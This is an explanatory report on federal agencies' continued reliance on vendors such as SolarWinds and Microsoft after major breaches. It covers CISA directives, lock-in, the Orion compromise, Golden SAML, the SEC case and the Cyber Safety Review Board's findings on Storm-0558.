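# Continued government reliance on software vendors after major security failures

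## How do agencies come to depend on a software vendor, and how can they stop?

US government agencies buy much of their software from commercial companies, three of which had serious failures between 2020 and 2024. Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring product. Security specialists call an attack that reaches customers through a trusted product or update a supply-chain compromise. Attackers read government email held in Microsoft's cloud. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed government computers and a great many others. The federal government did not respond with a general order to replace any of these products. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian agencies' networks, lists its binding orders in *Cybersecurity Directives*. Of the 25 issued from 2015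 to the end of 2024, only one names a vendor whose products agencies had to remove, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky.

### From purchase to dependence

No single office chooses software for the whole federal government, and each agency's own officials ordinarily decide what to install and when to stop using it. The United States Code's *Information Security* (2021) leaves the selection of specific security products to individual agencies. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, oversees security policy, and the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can use.

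A department that wants a new cloud email service signs a contract with a vendor, a company that sells software or cloud services to agencies, either directly or through a reseller. Using a reseller gives attackers another company to target. *What to Make of Microsoft's Year in Cybersecurity* (Grotto, 2022) recounts that Microsoft warned more than 140 resellers and service providers that the SolarWinds attackers had targeted them. The attackers had broken into 14 of them by October 2021.

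Because the service runs in the vendor's data centres, it also goes through FedRAMP, the federal programme that reviews the security of cloud services before agencies rely on them. The vendor pays an outside firm to assess the service and make a recommendation to FedRAMP. A successful vendor used to receive an "authorization", which was easily confused with the agency's own approval. Under rules released in June 2026, FedRAMP grants a "certification" instead, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Certifications under the older review path will stay active until at least the end of 2028, on FedRAMP's current timetable. Software that an agency installs on its own servers, as agencies did with Orion, does not need FedRAMP's review.

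The department still decides whether to run the service. A senior official signs an authorization to operate, formally accepting the risk of running the system. This includes risk to the agency, to individuals and to the nation, according to *Security Authorization (to Operate)*, a glossary entry from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under draft rules in FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), the department would then send FedRAMP a copy of its authorization letter.

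The official authorizes a whole system, which may contain products from several vendors. The system needs a valid authorization both to start operating and to continue (NIST, 2021). In principle, the official could withdraw authorization after a vendor's failure, but that would stop the whole system, including the parts that work. Replacing the vendor's product with a rival's is less disruptive, but it changes what the official approved and so is likely to lead to more review.

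After a department moves its staff onto a vendor's email service, administrators and help desk staff learn its settings and faults, and other offices connect their archives, calendars and forms to it. After a few years, the department's work depends on the service, and the contract price reflects little of that dependence.

All of this adds to the switching cost, which is everything an agency spends or risks by moving to another product, including migration, retraining, new approvals, lost work and errors. Grotto adds the damage to morale when staff dislike the replacement. He also points to network effects, where a product becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. A department can't sensibly trial a different collaboration tool with a tenth of its staff, because the tool is only useful if their colleagues use it too.

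Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a customer with a vendor it would not choose if it were starting again. It is hard to observe from outside because satisfied and trapped customers both renew. Grotto cites research by Omdia, a consultancy, which put Microsoft's share of federal office-productivity software at 85 percent. Google, which sells the main rival product, commissioned the study with a trade association, so the figure needs some caution. Even if accurate, it shows Microsoft's dominance but not how many agencies would leave without switching costs. In a follow-up survey of public-sector technology decision-makers, 57 percent gave reducing work for their IT departments as a reason for choosing a collaboration vendor, making it the most common reason. Reducing that work is a real benefit, but it can also leave an organisation with no staff who know how to run another product.

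Agencies can come to depend on a vendor after accepting a free or heavily discounted product. After a series of foreign cyberattacks in the early 2020s, Microsoft offered agencies a free security upgrade. ProPublica found that customers who installed it were effectively locked in, because switching to a competitor after the trial would be cumbersome and costly. Microsoft said its only goal had been to support an urgent request from the administration at the time. ProPublica sees the same risk in deals the Trump administration announced in 2025 for tools built on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The deals offered agencies OpenAI's ChatGPT for $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents. Agencies will not necessarily become dependent on these tools, but the low prices remove one of the usual reasons to hesitate before adopting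 them.

### Why some products are harder to remove

Switching costs are highest for software that other software relies on or that protects other systems. President Biden's 2021 executive order on cybersecurity calls much of this software "critical software", a category that covers programs needing elevated privileges or direct access to networks. The discussion below deals mainly with identity systems, email, network monitoring and endpoint security.

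An identity system checks who users are and what they may open. Other applications rely on these checks, so replacing the system means reconnecting all of them, and a mistake can lock out staff or let in intruders. Replacing email is less risky but affects everyone, and a department has to move years of old messages intact because the law requires it to keep many of them.

Network-monitoring software monitors traffic across an agency's machines and often stores the passwords it needs to do so. In December 2020, CISA's *ED 21-01* ordered civilian agencies to treat every machine monitored by SolarWinds' compromised Orion software as compromised too, and to reset every credential Orion had stored. An agency that removes such a product loses its view of its own network until a replacement is running. Grotto nonetheless regards Orion as one of the easier products to leave, because customers could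 switch it off and then, in his words, "forgive or cancel", while organisations that relied on Microsoft had no such simple choice. One of SolarWinds' competitors advertised a same-day replacement, though it had a commercial interest in making the switch sound easy.

Endpoint security software watches each computer for attacks, which requires deep access to the machine. In explaining its case against Kaspersky in 2017, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) cited antivirus products' "broad access to files and elevated privileges," Federal News Network reported. That access makes a failure in the product dangerous. It also makes the product awkward to remove, because an agency that deletes it before a substitute is ready leaves every computer unprotected.

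### The ladder of responses

When a product fails, an agency can take any of the steps below, which are listed from mildest to most severe. It can take several at once.

| Response | What happens to the product | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | The agency installs the vendor's fix and carries on | The agency itself; CISA |
| Disconnect for a time | The agency takes it off the network until it is safe to restore | The agency itself; CISA |
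| Restrict use | The agency keeps it under conditions, such as extra safeguards or fewer permitted uses | The agency itself; CISA |
| Stop new purchases | The agency signs no new contracts or renewals, though installed copies may stay | The agency itself; GSA, for its own contract lists; a debarring official; certain cabinet-level officials, through a supply-chain exclusion |
| Replace | The agency removes it and moves the work to something else | The agency itself; DHS, through a binding operational directive; certain cabinet-level officials, through a supply-chain removal order |

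An agency drops a vendor only when it permanently stops using the vendor's product. An agency that disconnects a product for a month and then reinstalls it has not dropped the vendor.

CISA's quickest tool is the emergency directive, a binding order for civilian agencies to act on an urgent threat. Congress requires CISA to use the least intrusive means possible and to keep the order in force for the shortest practicable period, which pushes the agency towards milder steps. Emergency directives don't cover national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command, or the more sensitive systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

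Most emergency directives order agencies to fix something. MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026) reported that in February 2026 CISA gave agencies about two days to install updates for certain Cisco networking products. Of the twelve emergency directives on CISA's list up to 2024, six concern Microsoft's products or its corporate email, and all six have "mitigate" or "mitigating" in their titles. CISA sometimes combines steps, as in *ED 25-03*, which required agencies to disconnect Cisco firewalls that the company no longer supported and upgrade those that would stay in service.

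The Orion order shows that restrictions on software can be eased as well as tightened. CISA first told agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately and confirm by noon the next day that they had. Less than four weeks later, it issued guidance setting a minimum version and security conditions for agencies that "accept the risk" of running Orion. Agencies could again decide whether to keep using it, although those with evidence of deeper intrusion had to consult CISA first.

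Emergency directives also suit some failures better than others. The statute defines information security as protection from *unauthorized* access, disruption and the like, which plainly covers a Russian intruder. It is much less clear whether the definition covers a vendor that accidentally breaks its customers' computers with an update they had agreed to receive.

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, an agency's suspending and debarring official can bar a company from new federal contracts temporarily during an investigation (suspension) or for a fixed period, generally no more than three years (debarment). The bar applies across the executive branch unless an agency head gives compelling reasons for an exception, but agencies may let existing contracts continue.

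Debarment is poorly suited to security failures. The causes listed in FAR's *Subpart 9.4* (2026) are mainly fraud, theft, false statements and seriously bad performance of a contract. They don't include selling a vulnerable product, so an official would have to argue that the vendor had failed to perform or rely on a catch-all for other serious causes. The official must also use debarment only to protect the government, never to punish, and should consider whether the vendor cooperated and fixed the problem. A vendor that apologises, helps investigators and rewrites its code therefore has a good argument against being debarred.

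Officials can use a supply-chain exclusion against products or suppliers they consider a security risk. An interagency council recommends the exclusion, and the secretary of defense, the secretary of homeland security or the director of national intelligence can then order it, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). Agencies under such an order may not buy the product or renew a contract for it, and they may also have to remove it. The law allowing these orders dates from 2018, but the first published order came in September 2025. It covered Acronis, a Swiss data-protection company, and applied only to the intelligence community and to systems holding especially sensitive intelligence. The Defense Department can separately designate a company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets it exclude the company's products from its own systems and contracts.

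GSA can also cut off purchases much less formally, by removing a vendor from its contract lists. It removed Acronis products within days of the intelligence director's order, according to Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025). GSA decided to take Kaspersky off the lists in July 2017, two months before DHS ordered agencies to remove the software, according to the Center for Internet Security's *DHS Issues Binding Operational Directive on Kaspersky Products* (2017).

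That DHS order is the clearest example of a forced replacement across the civilian government. It was a binding operational directive, a compulsory instruction to which Congress did not attach the "least intrusive means" condition. CISA's *BOD 17-01* gave agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems, 60 days to write a removal plan and 90 days to start carrying it out, and required a progress report every 30 days until they finished. Each plan had to cover the agency's contracts with Kaspersky, the protections it would lose, any replacement it had chosen and the associated costs. But the order did not cover Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products.

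CISA has since ordered agencies to remove other products, but on different grounds. Its 2026 directive covers edge devices, the equipment where an agency's network meets the internet. HSToday's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Strengthen Edge Device Security* reports that agencies must remove any of these devices that the manufacturer no longer supports. An agency can comply by buying a newer model from the same company.

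Kaspersky and Acronis are both foreign companies, so neither case is much of a precedent for removing a large American supplier after a breach. DHS also didn't promise agencies any money to carry out the Kaspersky order. It acknowledged that compliance could affect budgets and advised agencies' technology and purchasing officials to talk to their chief financial officers.

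## Did agencies drop SolarWinds after the 2020 compromise?

CISA's December 2020 order to disconnect Orion was temporary for agencies that found no deeper intrusion. SolarWinds' own figures suggest that most of its federal customers then renewed their contracts, but the figures don't show which agencies, if any, left permanently.

### How the attackers used Orion

Officers of Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. They first put test code into the company's Orion software, and in February 2020 they began adding malicious code to a file that was included in several Orion updates.

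The attackers had access to SolarWinds' build process, which turns programmers' code into a finished product. SolarWinds therefore signed the tampered updates as its own and offered them to customers from late March to early June 2020. A digital signature confirms who published a file and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but it does not protect against changes made before signing.

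The tampered file contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the computers running Orion. It stayed inactive for about two weeks after installation to avoid detection, then gathered information about the customer's systems and connected to servers the attackers controlled. The attackers used that information to decide which customers to pursue and installed more malware on those customers' networks. A cybersecurity firm found the first evidence in November 2020.

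SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tampered update and that the attackers broke into fewer than 100 of them. The common description of the attack as having 18,000 victims therefore overstates the damage. A National Security Council official put the number of compromised federal agencies at nine. GAO repeats these figures but did not produce them.

The count of nine compromised agencies may be too low, because some agencies kept poor records. GAO collected reports that 23 large civilian agencies had sent to CISA. Five reported anomalous activity on their networks, 14 reported none, and four answered "not applicable" or left the question blank. But six of the 23 said they couldn't produce enough data to work out what had happened, so they could have missed an intrusion.

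### Forged logins

Removing Orion could not have protected every victim. Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director at the time, said nearly a third of them had never used SolarWinds software, according to a 2024 ProPublica investigation. He told senators in March 2021 that the attackers had reached the data they wanted largely in Microsoft's Office 365 cloud, by compromising the systems that manage identity.

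One of the attackers' techniques was Golden SAML, named after a standard that computer systems use to exchange login information. Many organisations ran a Microsoft product called Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) on their own servers so that staff could use cloud services with a single login. AD FS checks a user's identity and issues a digital pass, called a token, which it signs with a secret key. The cloud service checks the signature to confirm that the token is genuine. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens and impersonate users.

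An attacker first has to get into the organisation's own network, through Orion's backdoor or something as ordinary as a phishing email. The attacker then finds the AD FS server, copies the key and creates a token for any user, including an administrator with the highest level of access. The cloud service accepts the token as genuine. Extra checks, such as codes sent by text message, don't help because the token counts as proof that the user has already passed them. In the logs, the attacker looks like a real employee.

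ProPublica reported that the attackers used this weakness to take data from the National Institutes of Health and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons stockpile. They also got into dozens of Treasury Department email accounts, including those of its highest-ranking officials. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, played down the technique's importance. He told senators in 2021 that the attackers had used it in only 15 percent of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by then, though he acknowledged there were other victims.

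Andrew Harris, a security specialist at Microsoft, told ProPublica that he found the weakness after investigating a 2016 breach at a technology company and spent several years urging Microsoft to address it. As a stopgap, he wanted Microsoft to advise customers to turn off single sign-on, which lets staff use several programs with one login. Microsoft's Security Response Center, which decides which reported flaws need fixing, declined to act, reasoning that an attacker would already have to be inside the customer's network.

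Harris said the product's managers agreed the problem was serious but objected to his proposal. They feared a public warning would alert attackers. They also worried about Microsoft's chances of winning a large Pentagon cloud contract and about alienating the federal government, whose employees couldn't have used their mandatory smart cards to reach the cloud with the feature off.

The security company CyberArk described the weakness publicly in 2017, and researchers from another company, Mandiant, released tools for exploiting it in 2019. Harris left Microsoft in August 2020. After the attack became public that December, Microsoft advised customers to turn off the feature, as Harris had proposed.

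Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. A spokesperson said its assessment of the issue "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus." A CyberArk employee gave that defence some support, recalling that other security researchers had also dismissed the danger. Harris had a grievance and had gone to work for CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor, but three former colleagues remembered him complaining at the time, and a New York Police Department official confirmed that Harris had warned him. The evidence that he raised the alarm is strong, but the claim that Microsoft put sales first depends more on his memory of private conversations, and the two managers he named did not return ProPublica's calls.

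### Switching Orion off and on again

On the night of Sunday 13 December, CISA (2020) announced Emergency Directive 21-01, which ordered agencies to disconnect Orion and gave their chief information officers until noon on Monday to confirm that they had complied. Agencies with the necessary skills first had to copy the machines' memory and disks for investigators. CISA described disconnection as "the only known mitigation measure currently available" and barred agencies from reinstalling Orion with SolarWinds' forthcoming patches until it gave further guidance.

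A CISA official later told GAO that most agencies with affected versions had completed the required steps and reported back, but that doesn't show how many met the noon deadline.

CISA could act so quickly partly because it knew what to look for. It published the tampered file's name and hash, a digital fingerprint agencies could use to find exact copies. On 18 December, five days after the order, CISA narrowed the list of affected versions to those known to contain the backdoor. On 30 December it gave agencies still running clean versions one day to install a newer release. The National Security Agency (NSA) examined that release and verified that the malicious code was gone.

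The guidance of 6 January 2021 set different conditions depending on what an agency had found on its network.

| What the agency found | Conditions for running Orion |
|---|---|
| The network had never run a version with the backdoor | Upgrade Orion and tighten its security settings |
| The backdoor had, at most, contacted the attackers, who went no further | Complete a forensic investigation, update CISA, rebuild Orion from scratch and replace its credentials |
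| The attackers had gone further into the network | Keep the affected machines disconnected and consult CISA before rebuilding |

Every agency that ran Orion also had to cut it off from the public internet, watch its logs and keep them for at least 180 days, and install SolarWinds' updates within 48 hours. CISA prohibited agencies from using AD FS for Orion logins because the attackers were exploiting it.

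CISA warned that even the version of Orion the NSA had checked might be risky, because the attackers had spent a long time inside SolarWinds' build process and probably knew the code well enough to find other weaknesses. It asked agencies to weigh this danger against the value of seeing what was happening on their networks. Officials who approved Orion's return could rely on the NSA's finding about the known backdoor but had no comparable assurance about undiscovered flaws.

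Removing the attackers took much longer than disconnecting Orion. In April 2021, CISA gave agencies with evidence of deeper intrusion until 16 July to follow its instructions for finding and removing them. By August, eight agencies had reported completing the preparatory steps, according to GAO. Four had also completed the removal work or planned to, with some departures from CISA's instructions, while the other four did not need to go further. GAO cautioned that the attackers might still have undiscovered access.

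CISA took a similar approach in early 2024 to two Ivanti products, Connect Secure and Policy Secure, which control access to organisations' networks, including remote access by staff. Attackers were exploiting flaws in both. On 31 January, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* gave federal civilian agencies until 11:59 p.m. on Friday 2 February to disconnect every copy. Officials had identified about 15 agencies that used the products, according to Government Executive's *Agencies must disconnect all exposed Ivanti products by Friday, cyber officials say* (2024). An agency could reconnect a product after resetting it to factory settings, rebuilding and upgrading it, and replacing exposed passwords, keys and certificates.

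A week after the deadline, CISA advised agencies to assume that a sophisticated attacker could leave malware that would survive a factory reset. Some attackers had also hidden evidence of their activity, which limited the usefulness of the tool for checking whether a device was clean. CISA's *Supplemental Direction V2* warned that continuing to operate the devices carried "significant risk", but allowed agencies to reconnect them. Agencies that had decided against reconnecting did not have to do anything further. Neither direction gives the number of agencies that decided against it.

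The Ivanti order is in one respect more striking than the Orion order, because CISA let agencies reconnect devices while warning that the prescribed cleaning might not have worked. The NSA had at least confirmed that the new version of Orion was free of the known malicious code. Congress's limits on emergency directives may help explain CISA's decision, since a permanent ban would be hard to reconcile with them.

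### Did federal customers stay?

SolarWinds lost fewer customers than it had expected. In February 2021 the company forecast that the renewal rate for its maintenance contracts, which pay for updates and technical support, would fall to the low to mid 80s that year, from more than 90 percent historically. The rate in the first quarter was 87 percent, according to CRN's *SolarWinds Notches 87 Percent Customer Renewal Rate Despite Hack*.

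Federal customers renewed at a slightly lower rate than commercial ones, though CRN gives no separate figure. SolarWinds' chief financial officer, Barton Kalsu, said the company was having to work "a little bit harder" to keep federal customers. Its chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, said he had spent a disproportionate amount of time with them. SolarWinds' largest customer, a federal one the executives did not name, renewed and expanded its licence.

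SolarWinds' overall maintenance renewal rate continued to recover. The company told investors that customers had renewed 88 percent of the maintenance contracts that came due in 2021.

SolarWinds' renewal rate reached 91 percent in the first quarter of 2022, close to the low to mid 90s that the company described as its historical range. Both figures cover all customers, so federal renewals may have recovered at a different pace. The figures also come from executives who had reason to give investors good news.

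SolarWinds' revenue from new licences fell by almost a third, from $37 million in the first quarter of 2020 to $24.9 million in the first quarter of 2021. Subscription revenue rose by 16 percent over the same period, so some of the decline may reflect customers choosing subscriptions instead. In December, Fortune (2021) reported that the company's latest quarterly revenue was down only 1.9 percent from a year earlier.

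By spring 2021, Mimecast, a private email security company, was the only customer that had publicly announced it was leaving SolarWinds, according to CRN. Attackers had used Orion to compromise a certificate that Mimecast used for Microsoft logins, and Mimecast replaced Orion with a Cisco product. No federal agency had announced that it was leaving, but an agency could have left quietly or waited for its contract to run out.

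Settling the question would require searching several years of federal contract records for each agency, and even that might not be enough. Many agencies buy through resellers, so the records may not list SolarWinds as the contractor. An agency can also let a maintenance contract lapse and keep running the old software, or keep paying for software it has switched off. The Defense Department is even harder to trace because the directive did not require it to report to CISA.

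SolarWinds evidently expected to keep its federal business. After the attack, it bought Monalytic, a contractor that had supported its federal customers for more than a decade, and said it did so to serve them better. In February 2025, SolarWinds agreed to a sale to the private equity firm Turn/River Capital that would take it off the stock exchange, according to its *Form 10-K*. Later evidence may therefore be scarcer, since private companies seldom publish their renewal rates.

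On this evidence, most federal customers probably stayed. An agency's willingness to disconnect a product overnight doesn't reliably predict whether it will drop the vendor. The tampered file was a clear reason to disconnect Orion, but agencies could also use it to check that the replacement version no longer contained the problem. Once the NSA had done that check, agencies that wanted to keep Orion had an official way to resume using it.

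### The SEC's case

The government's broader response applied to software companies in general, through a 2021 executive order and the security attestations that agencies later sought from vendors. The main federal case against SolarWinds itself came from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the rules on what public companies tell investors. In October 2023, the SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, for fraud and internal control failures.

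The SEC (2023) alleged that SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, overstated the company's security and disclosed only generic risks while knowing of specific weaknesses. In a 2018 presentation, a company engineer described its remote access setup as "not very secure" and warned that an intruder could do almost anything without being noticed until it was too late. In June 2020, while investigating an attack on a customer, Brown wrote that "our backends are not that resilient". The SEC sought financial penalties and an order barring Brown from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

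In July 2024 the court dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. It found that the company's first disclosures about the attack were not misleading and that rules on internal accounting controls did not cover cybersecurity, according to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*. Fraud claims about a security statement on the company's website survived.

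McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) reports that the two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle. On 20 November the SEC instead dropped the case permanently, so the remaining claims never went to trial. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said it was acting "in the exercise of its discretion" and did not explain further. The agreement filed with the court, the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), contains no penalty or admission of wrongdoing. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* quotes Ramakrishna as saying his team had "acted with integrity throughout".

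The SEC's lawsuit concerned what SolarWinds told investors, so a victory would not have removed Orion from government networks. A fraud judgment might have given officials grounds to consider debarring the company from new contracts, but the case ended without one. By then, agencies had been free to run Orion again for almost five years.

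## How did Storm-0558 read government email, and what did the review board find?

In May and June 2023, hackers working in China's interests, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, read State and Commerce Department email held in Microsoft's cloud. The weakness was inside Microsoft's service, and only Microsoft could fix it. Agencies running Orion had been able to disconnect the tampered program, but these departments had no such program on their own machines.

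The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of officials and private experts created under a 2021 executive order, investigated major cyber incidents. In August 2023 the secretary of homeland security, Alejandro Mayorkas, announced that it would examine the intrusion and the security of cloud identity systems more generally. The board took evidence from 20 organisations, including Microsoft, three of its cloud competitors and the two departments. DHS published the findings on 2 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*.

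### A consumer key that opened government mailboxes

Like the SolarWinds attackers, Storm-0558 forged login tokens with a stolen signing key, the secret used to prove that a token is genuine. The SolarWinds attackers first had to break into each organisation's network to steal its key, but Storm-0558 had one of Microsoft's keys, so it didn't need to enter a customer's network.

Microsoft ran one identity system for consumers, such as people with Hotmail accounts, and another for businesses and governments, each with its own keys. Storm-0558's key was a consumer key that Microsoft had created in 2016. It should not have worked on government email, because it was too old and was meant only for consumer accounts.

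Providers periodically replace their signing keys and stop accepting the old ones, which is called rotation. Microsoft had automated rotation in its business system but still rotated consumer keys by hand, and did so infrequently. The board found that Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys in 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. Microsoft had meant to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but ran into difficulties while strengthening the consumer system. It had no automatic alert for aging active keys, and the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

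Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how a consumer key came to work on government accounts. Customers wanted applications that could handle both kinds of account, so in September 2018 Microsoft began publishing in one place the information needed to check both kinds of signature. A program using this source had to check that the signature was genuine and that the key was allowed to sign for that type of account. Microsoft's documentation covered the second check, but the ready-made code Microsoft gave developers performed only the first.

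Microsoft moved its email systems to the shared source in 2022. Its developers assumed the ready-made code did both checks, so they didn't add the missing one. After that, the mail service would open a government mailbox for anyone with a token signed by a valid consumer key.

Together, the old key and the missing check gave Storm-0558 access to essentially any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service for organisations. Microsoft does not know when the group discovered the flaw, but suggested to the board that the group might have found it by trial and error.

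Wiz, a cloud security company, concluded that the key could also sign tokens for many types of application other than email. Microsoft told the board it was confident, based on its logs and its tracking of the group, that the attackers had entered only Exchange Online. It believed they had chosen few targets to reduce the risk of detection, in which case their caution limited the number of victims more than Microsoft's defences did.

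### Whose email the attackers read

Microsoft identified 22 affected organisations and 503 related personal accounts worldwide. At least 391 of the accounts were in the United States. The organisations included three think tanks, four foreign government bodies and four educational institutions.

In Washington, the attackers got into accounts at the State Department, the Commerce Department and the House of Representatives. They read the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, and Representative Don Bacon, who sits on the House Armed Services Committee. The State Department eventually found 13 compromised accounts. The attackers took about 60,000 of the department's emails.

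The stolen messages were unclassified, according to CISA and FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023). They could still have been valuable to Chinese intelligence. Some of the State Department accounts belonged to staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing that June, and several of the senior officials managed relations with China. The attackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

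### How the State Department noticed

The State Department's security staff saw unusual activity in its mail systems on 15 June. The next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to Exchange Online mailboxes. The staff had worked out which applications normally opened the department's mailboxes, so that anything unfamiliar would stand out.

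The rule had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have been innocent. State investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft on Friday 16 June.

Microsoft first assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or compromised someone's device. On 26 June, it discovered that they were using tokens its own identity system had never issued. The board's dates appear inconsistent, because it also reports that Microsoft cancelled the stolen key on 24 June, two days before that discovery. Microsoft delayed approaching CISA because it wanted to be surer of the cause, and CISA contacted the company first.

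State could see the log because it paid for Microsoft's more expensive G5 government licence. Few if any of the other victims had bought a similar one. The board reports that the Commerce Department, which lacked the licence, learned of its intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft switched on the extra logging for new activity, but it couldn't supply the earlier mailbox records because it had never collected them. It initially told Commerce that the attackers had got in on 21 June, but other logs later showed access on 6 June.

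CISA reconstructed as much of the attack as it could without the stolen key and concluded that the attackers could not have avoided leaving traces in MailItemsAccessed. Any victim with the log would therefore have had evidence of the intrusion, but might not have noticed it. The board heard that few organisations analysed this very large log in detail, and State's rules drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access. Free logs would certainly have helped Commerce work out what it had lost, but it is less clear that they would have helped it catch the attackers.

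Members of Congress had objected to Microsoft's logging charges for years. At a June 2024 hearing, Representative Troy Carter raised the subject with Brad Smith, Microsoft's president (Miller, 2024, *House Committee Hearing to Assess Microsoft’s Cybersecurity Shortfalls*). Carter recalled Microsoft telling the committee after the SolarWinds attack that everything it did outside philanthropy was designed to generate a return. He pointed out that Microsoft had profited from the logs the State Department used to detect the Storm-0558 attack.

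Smith answered that the company had focused on the real cost of keeping logs, but added, "I wish we had moved faster and had gone farther." According to Carter, Microsoft announced free logging in the summer of 2023 and made the logs available to all federal customers the following February. Smith said the company now kept them for six months for all its business customers at no extra charge.

Microsoft had been charging customers for the logs they needed to detect a failure in Microsoft's own systems. Storing logs costs money, but an agency that chose a cheaper licence without them could not recover them later.

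### Why the board blamed Microsoft

The board concluded that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred". If Microsoft had kept rotating its consumer keys, the 2016 key would not have worked in 2023. If its mail service had made the missing check, the attackers could not have used a consumer key to reach State or Commerce. Microsoft might also have caught the attackers itself if it had set an alert for tokens generated differently from its own.

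The argument from the missing check is especially strong because it holds however the attackers got the key. The argument from rotation is slightly weaker because attackers with continuing access to Microsoft's keys could have stolen a newer one, and nobody knew whether Storm-0558 had such access.

The board also compared Microsoft with its competitors. Google had linked at least one entity connected to Storm-0558 with two earlier attacks: Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and other companies, and the 2011 theft of secrets used in RSA's login devices. Both had shown that spies were interested in identity systems. The board found that the other major cloud providers had since redesigned their systems with this threat in mind, while Microsoft had not given enough priority to rebuilding its older ones.

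Google recorded as many of its tokens as it could in a database so that it could recognise tokens it had not issued. Amazon Web Services gave each user separate keys and signed each request so that the signature authorised only one specific action. Oracle required each customer to have its own pair of keys. The board recommended the controls below, among others, to every provider.

| Control | What happened at Microsoft | What the control does |
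|---|---|---|
| Record every token issued | Microsoft's system accepted tokens it had never issued | The provider can reject a token missing from its records |
| Rotate keys automatically and often | Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys in 2021 | A stolen key works for only a short time |
| Use a separate key for each customer | One key could sign for all consumers and, through the flaw, for organisations | A stolen key opens one customer's accounts |
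| Put a private marker in each token | Microsoft had no alert that caught the forgeries | A token without the marker warns the provider of a forgery |
| Keep keys in isolated storage | Microsoft did not protect the consumer key well enough | An intruder elsewhere in the company has more trouble reaching the key |

Each control the board recommended was already in use at one or more major providers, so the controls were technically feasible, but any given provider may not have used all of them. The board based its descriptions of Google, Amazon and Oracle on meetings with those companies, which had an obvious interest in looking safer than Microsoft.

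The board's other main conclusion was that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. It gave seven reasons, the first three being that avoidable errors allowed the intrusion, that Microsoft failed to detect the theft of its own key, and that other providers had controls Microsoft lacked.

The board also faulted Microsoft for failing to spot a compromised laptop before letting it connect to the corporate network in an earlier intrusion. Microsoft had bought a networking company called Affirmed Networks in 2020 and given one of its engineers a login. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's laptop. The attackers captured a token from it, posed as the engineer and spent part of 2021 inside the network, where they looked for documents about identity systems.

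The board also cited Microsoft's slowness to correct its public account of the key's theft, and a separate attack that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the agency behind the SolarWinds compromise, had got into Microsoft's corporate email and later some of its source code. Finally, the board cited the importance of Microsoft's products to national security and the economy.

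These reasons are not equally strong. The board had not investigated the Russian attack, which fell outside its remit. The importance of Microsoft's products is a reason to hold the company to a high standard, but it is not evidence that Microsoft failed to meet one. The board's best evidence about culture is the decision to stop rotating keys after the outage without prioritising an automatic system to replace the old process. In making that choice, Microsoft's managers put keeping the service running ahead of limiting the damage from a stolen key. The board acknowledged that any one of the failings might be understandable and based its conclusion on all of them together.

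Some outside specialists thought the board had treated Microsoft fairly or even generously. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *CSRB Report on Microsoft* calls the board's findings a "well-earned rebuke" and argues that the board gave Microsoft the benefit of the doubt.

### The explanation Microsoft did not correct

On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published an apparent explanation of how the key was stolen. It said that a consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a crash dump, a snapshot of a program that engineers use to diagnose the failure. The dump should have excluded the signing key, but a software fault left it in. Staff then moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging area on the corporate network, and Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that area. Microsoft no longer had logs that could show the theft, but it called this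 the most probable explanation.

Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the board in November 2023 but did not correct its public account. The board repeatedly asked when it would do so, and Microsoft once replied that describing its deliberations would reveal legally privileged information. Microsoft added a correction on 12 March 2024, more than six months after the original post, as the board was finishing its review.

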